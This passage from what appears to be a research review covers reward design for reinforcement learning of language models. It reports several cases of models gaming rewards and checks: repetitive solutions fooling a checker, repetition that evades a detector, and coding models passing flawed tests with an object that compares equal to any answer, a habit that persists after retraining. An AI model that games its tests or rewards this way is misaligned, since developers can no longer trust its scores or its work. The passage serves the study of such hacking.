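Verma recommends a correctness gate after training a search agent whose added rewards for good behaviour rose while its accuracy fell. The efficiency terms in *ET-Agent* were gated because they multiplied the correctness reward, but correctness still fell by 12 points when those terms were not faded. Even with a gate, a model can get more reward from an approach that is right less often, as with SHAPE's reward.

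A correctness gate also depends on the accuracy of its checker. In another PURE experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and kept an outcome reward for some problems. At step 361, the checker began to accept long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and by step 365 training had collapsed. A correctness gate would have let these solutions through. The researchers tried giving zero reward to any solution that a program flagged as repetitive, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

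Removing the extra rewards isn't always safer. Verma reports that the search agent's training collapsed when the only reward was for how well its answers matched the correct ones, but not when it used several rewards. Without the behaviour rewards, the agent also made excessive tool calls. Using only an outcome reward gives the model fewer terms to exploit, but doesn't discourage behaviour that has no effect on the score.

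### Whether early habits survive

The remaining option is to use an exploitable reward for a limited time and then switch to an outcome reward, as *ExpRL* did. This works only if the switch comes before the model stops solving problems. In *Stop Summation*, that happened in fewer than 25 training steps when the reward summed the scores and after about 270 when it used the minimum score, so there is no standard safe length for the first stage.

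Nobody seems to have tested directly whether habits learned from partial credit on reasoning survive the switch. The closest evidence comes from coding. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with tests with three known loopholes. One let the model return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these tests but less than 10% of a complete set.

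By about step 180, 40% of solutions were hacks. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on the complete tests, and hacks fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and hacks rose above 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

The model had evidently kept some of what it learned. Throughout the training on complete tests, the researchers showed it hacked solutions and asked about them. About 73% of the time, it recognised that the solution was wrong, predicted that the flawed tests would accept it, and explained why, compared with 74% before the switch. In other copies of the model, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes and left one open. These copies moved to the open loophole, and 60 steps later they used it in between 49% and 61% of all their solutions.

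The earlier cheating may have mattered less than the 22 steps suggest. Beigi and colleagues don't report a control model trained on the complete tests from the start and then switched to the flawed ones. That model would also have had more programming practice than the untrained one, and might have found the loopholes in fewer than 164 steps.

Models can also carry habits from earlier training into reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated during reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on data that included some examples of cheating. When the researchers removed those examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero throughout. This suggests that even a short stage of earlier training can affect what a model does later, at least when the later reward can still be earned by cheating.

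An accurate outcome reward should suppress habits that lead to wrong answers, as it did in the coding experiment. But a padded solution can still be correct, and it then scores the same as a concise one, so the reward doesn't discourage the extra steps unless they use up the space the model needs to answer. If all the rollouts in a group are padded, GRPO also has no concise one to compare them with. A developer could check whether padding persists by counting trivial steps just before the switch and again at the end of training, and comparing the counts with those of a model trained on the outcome reward throughout.
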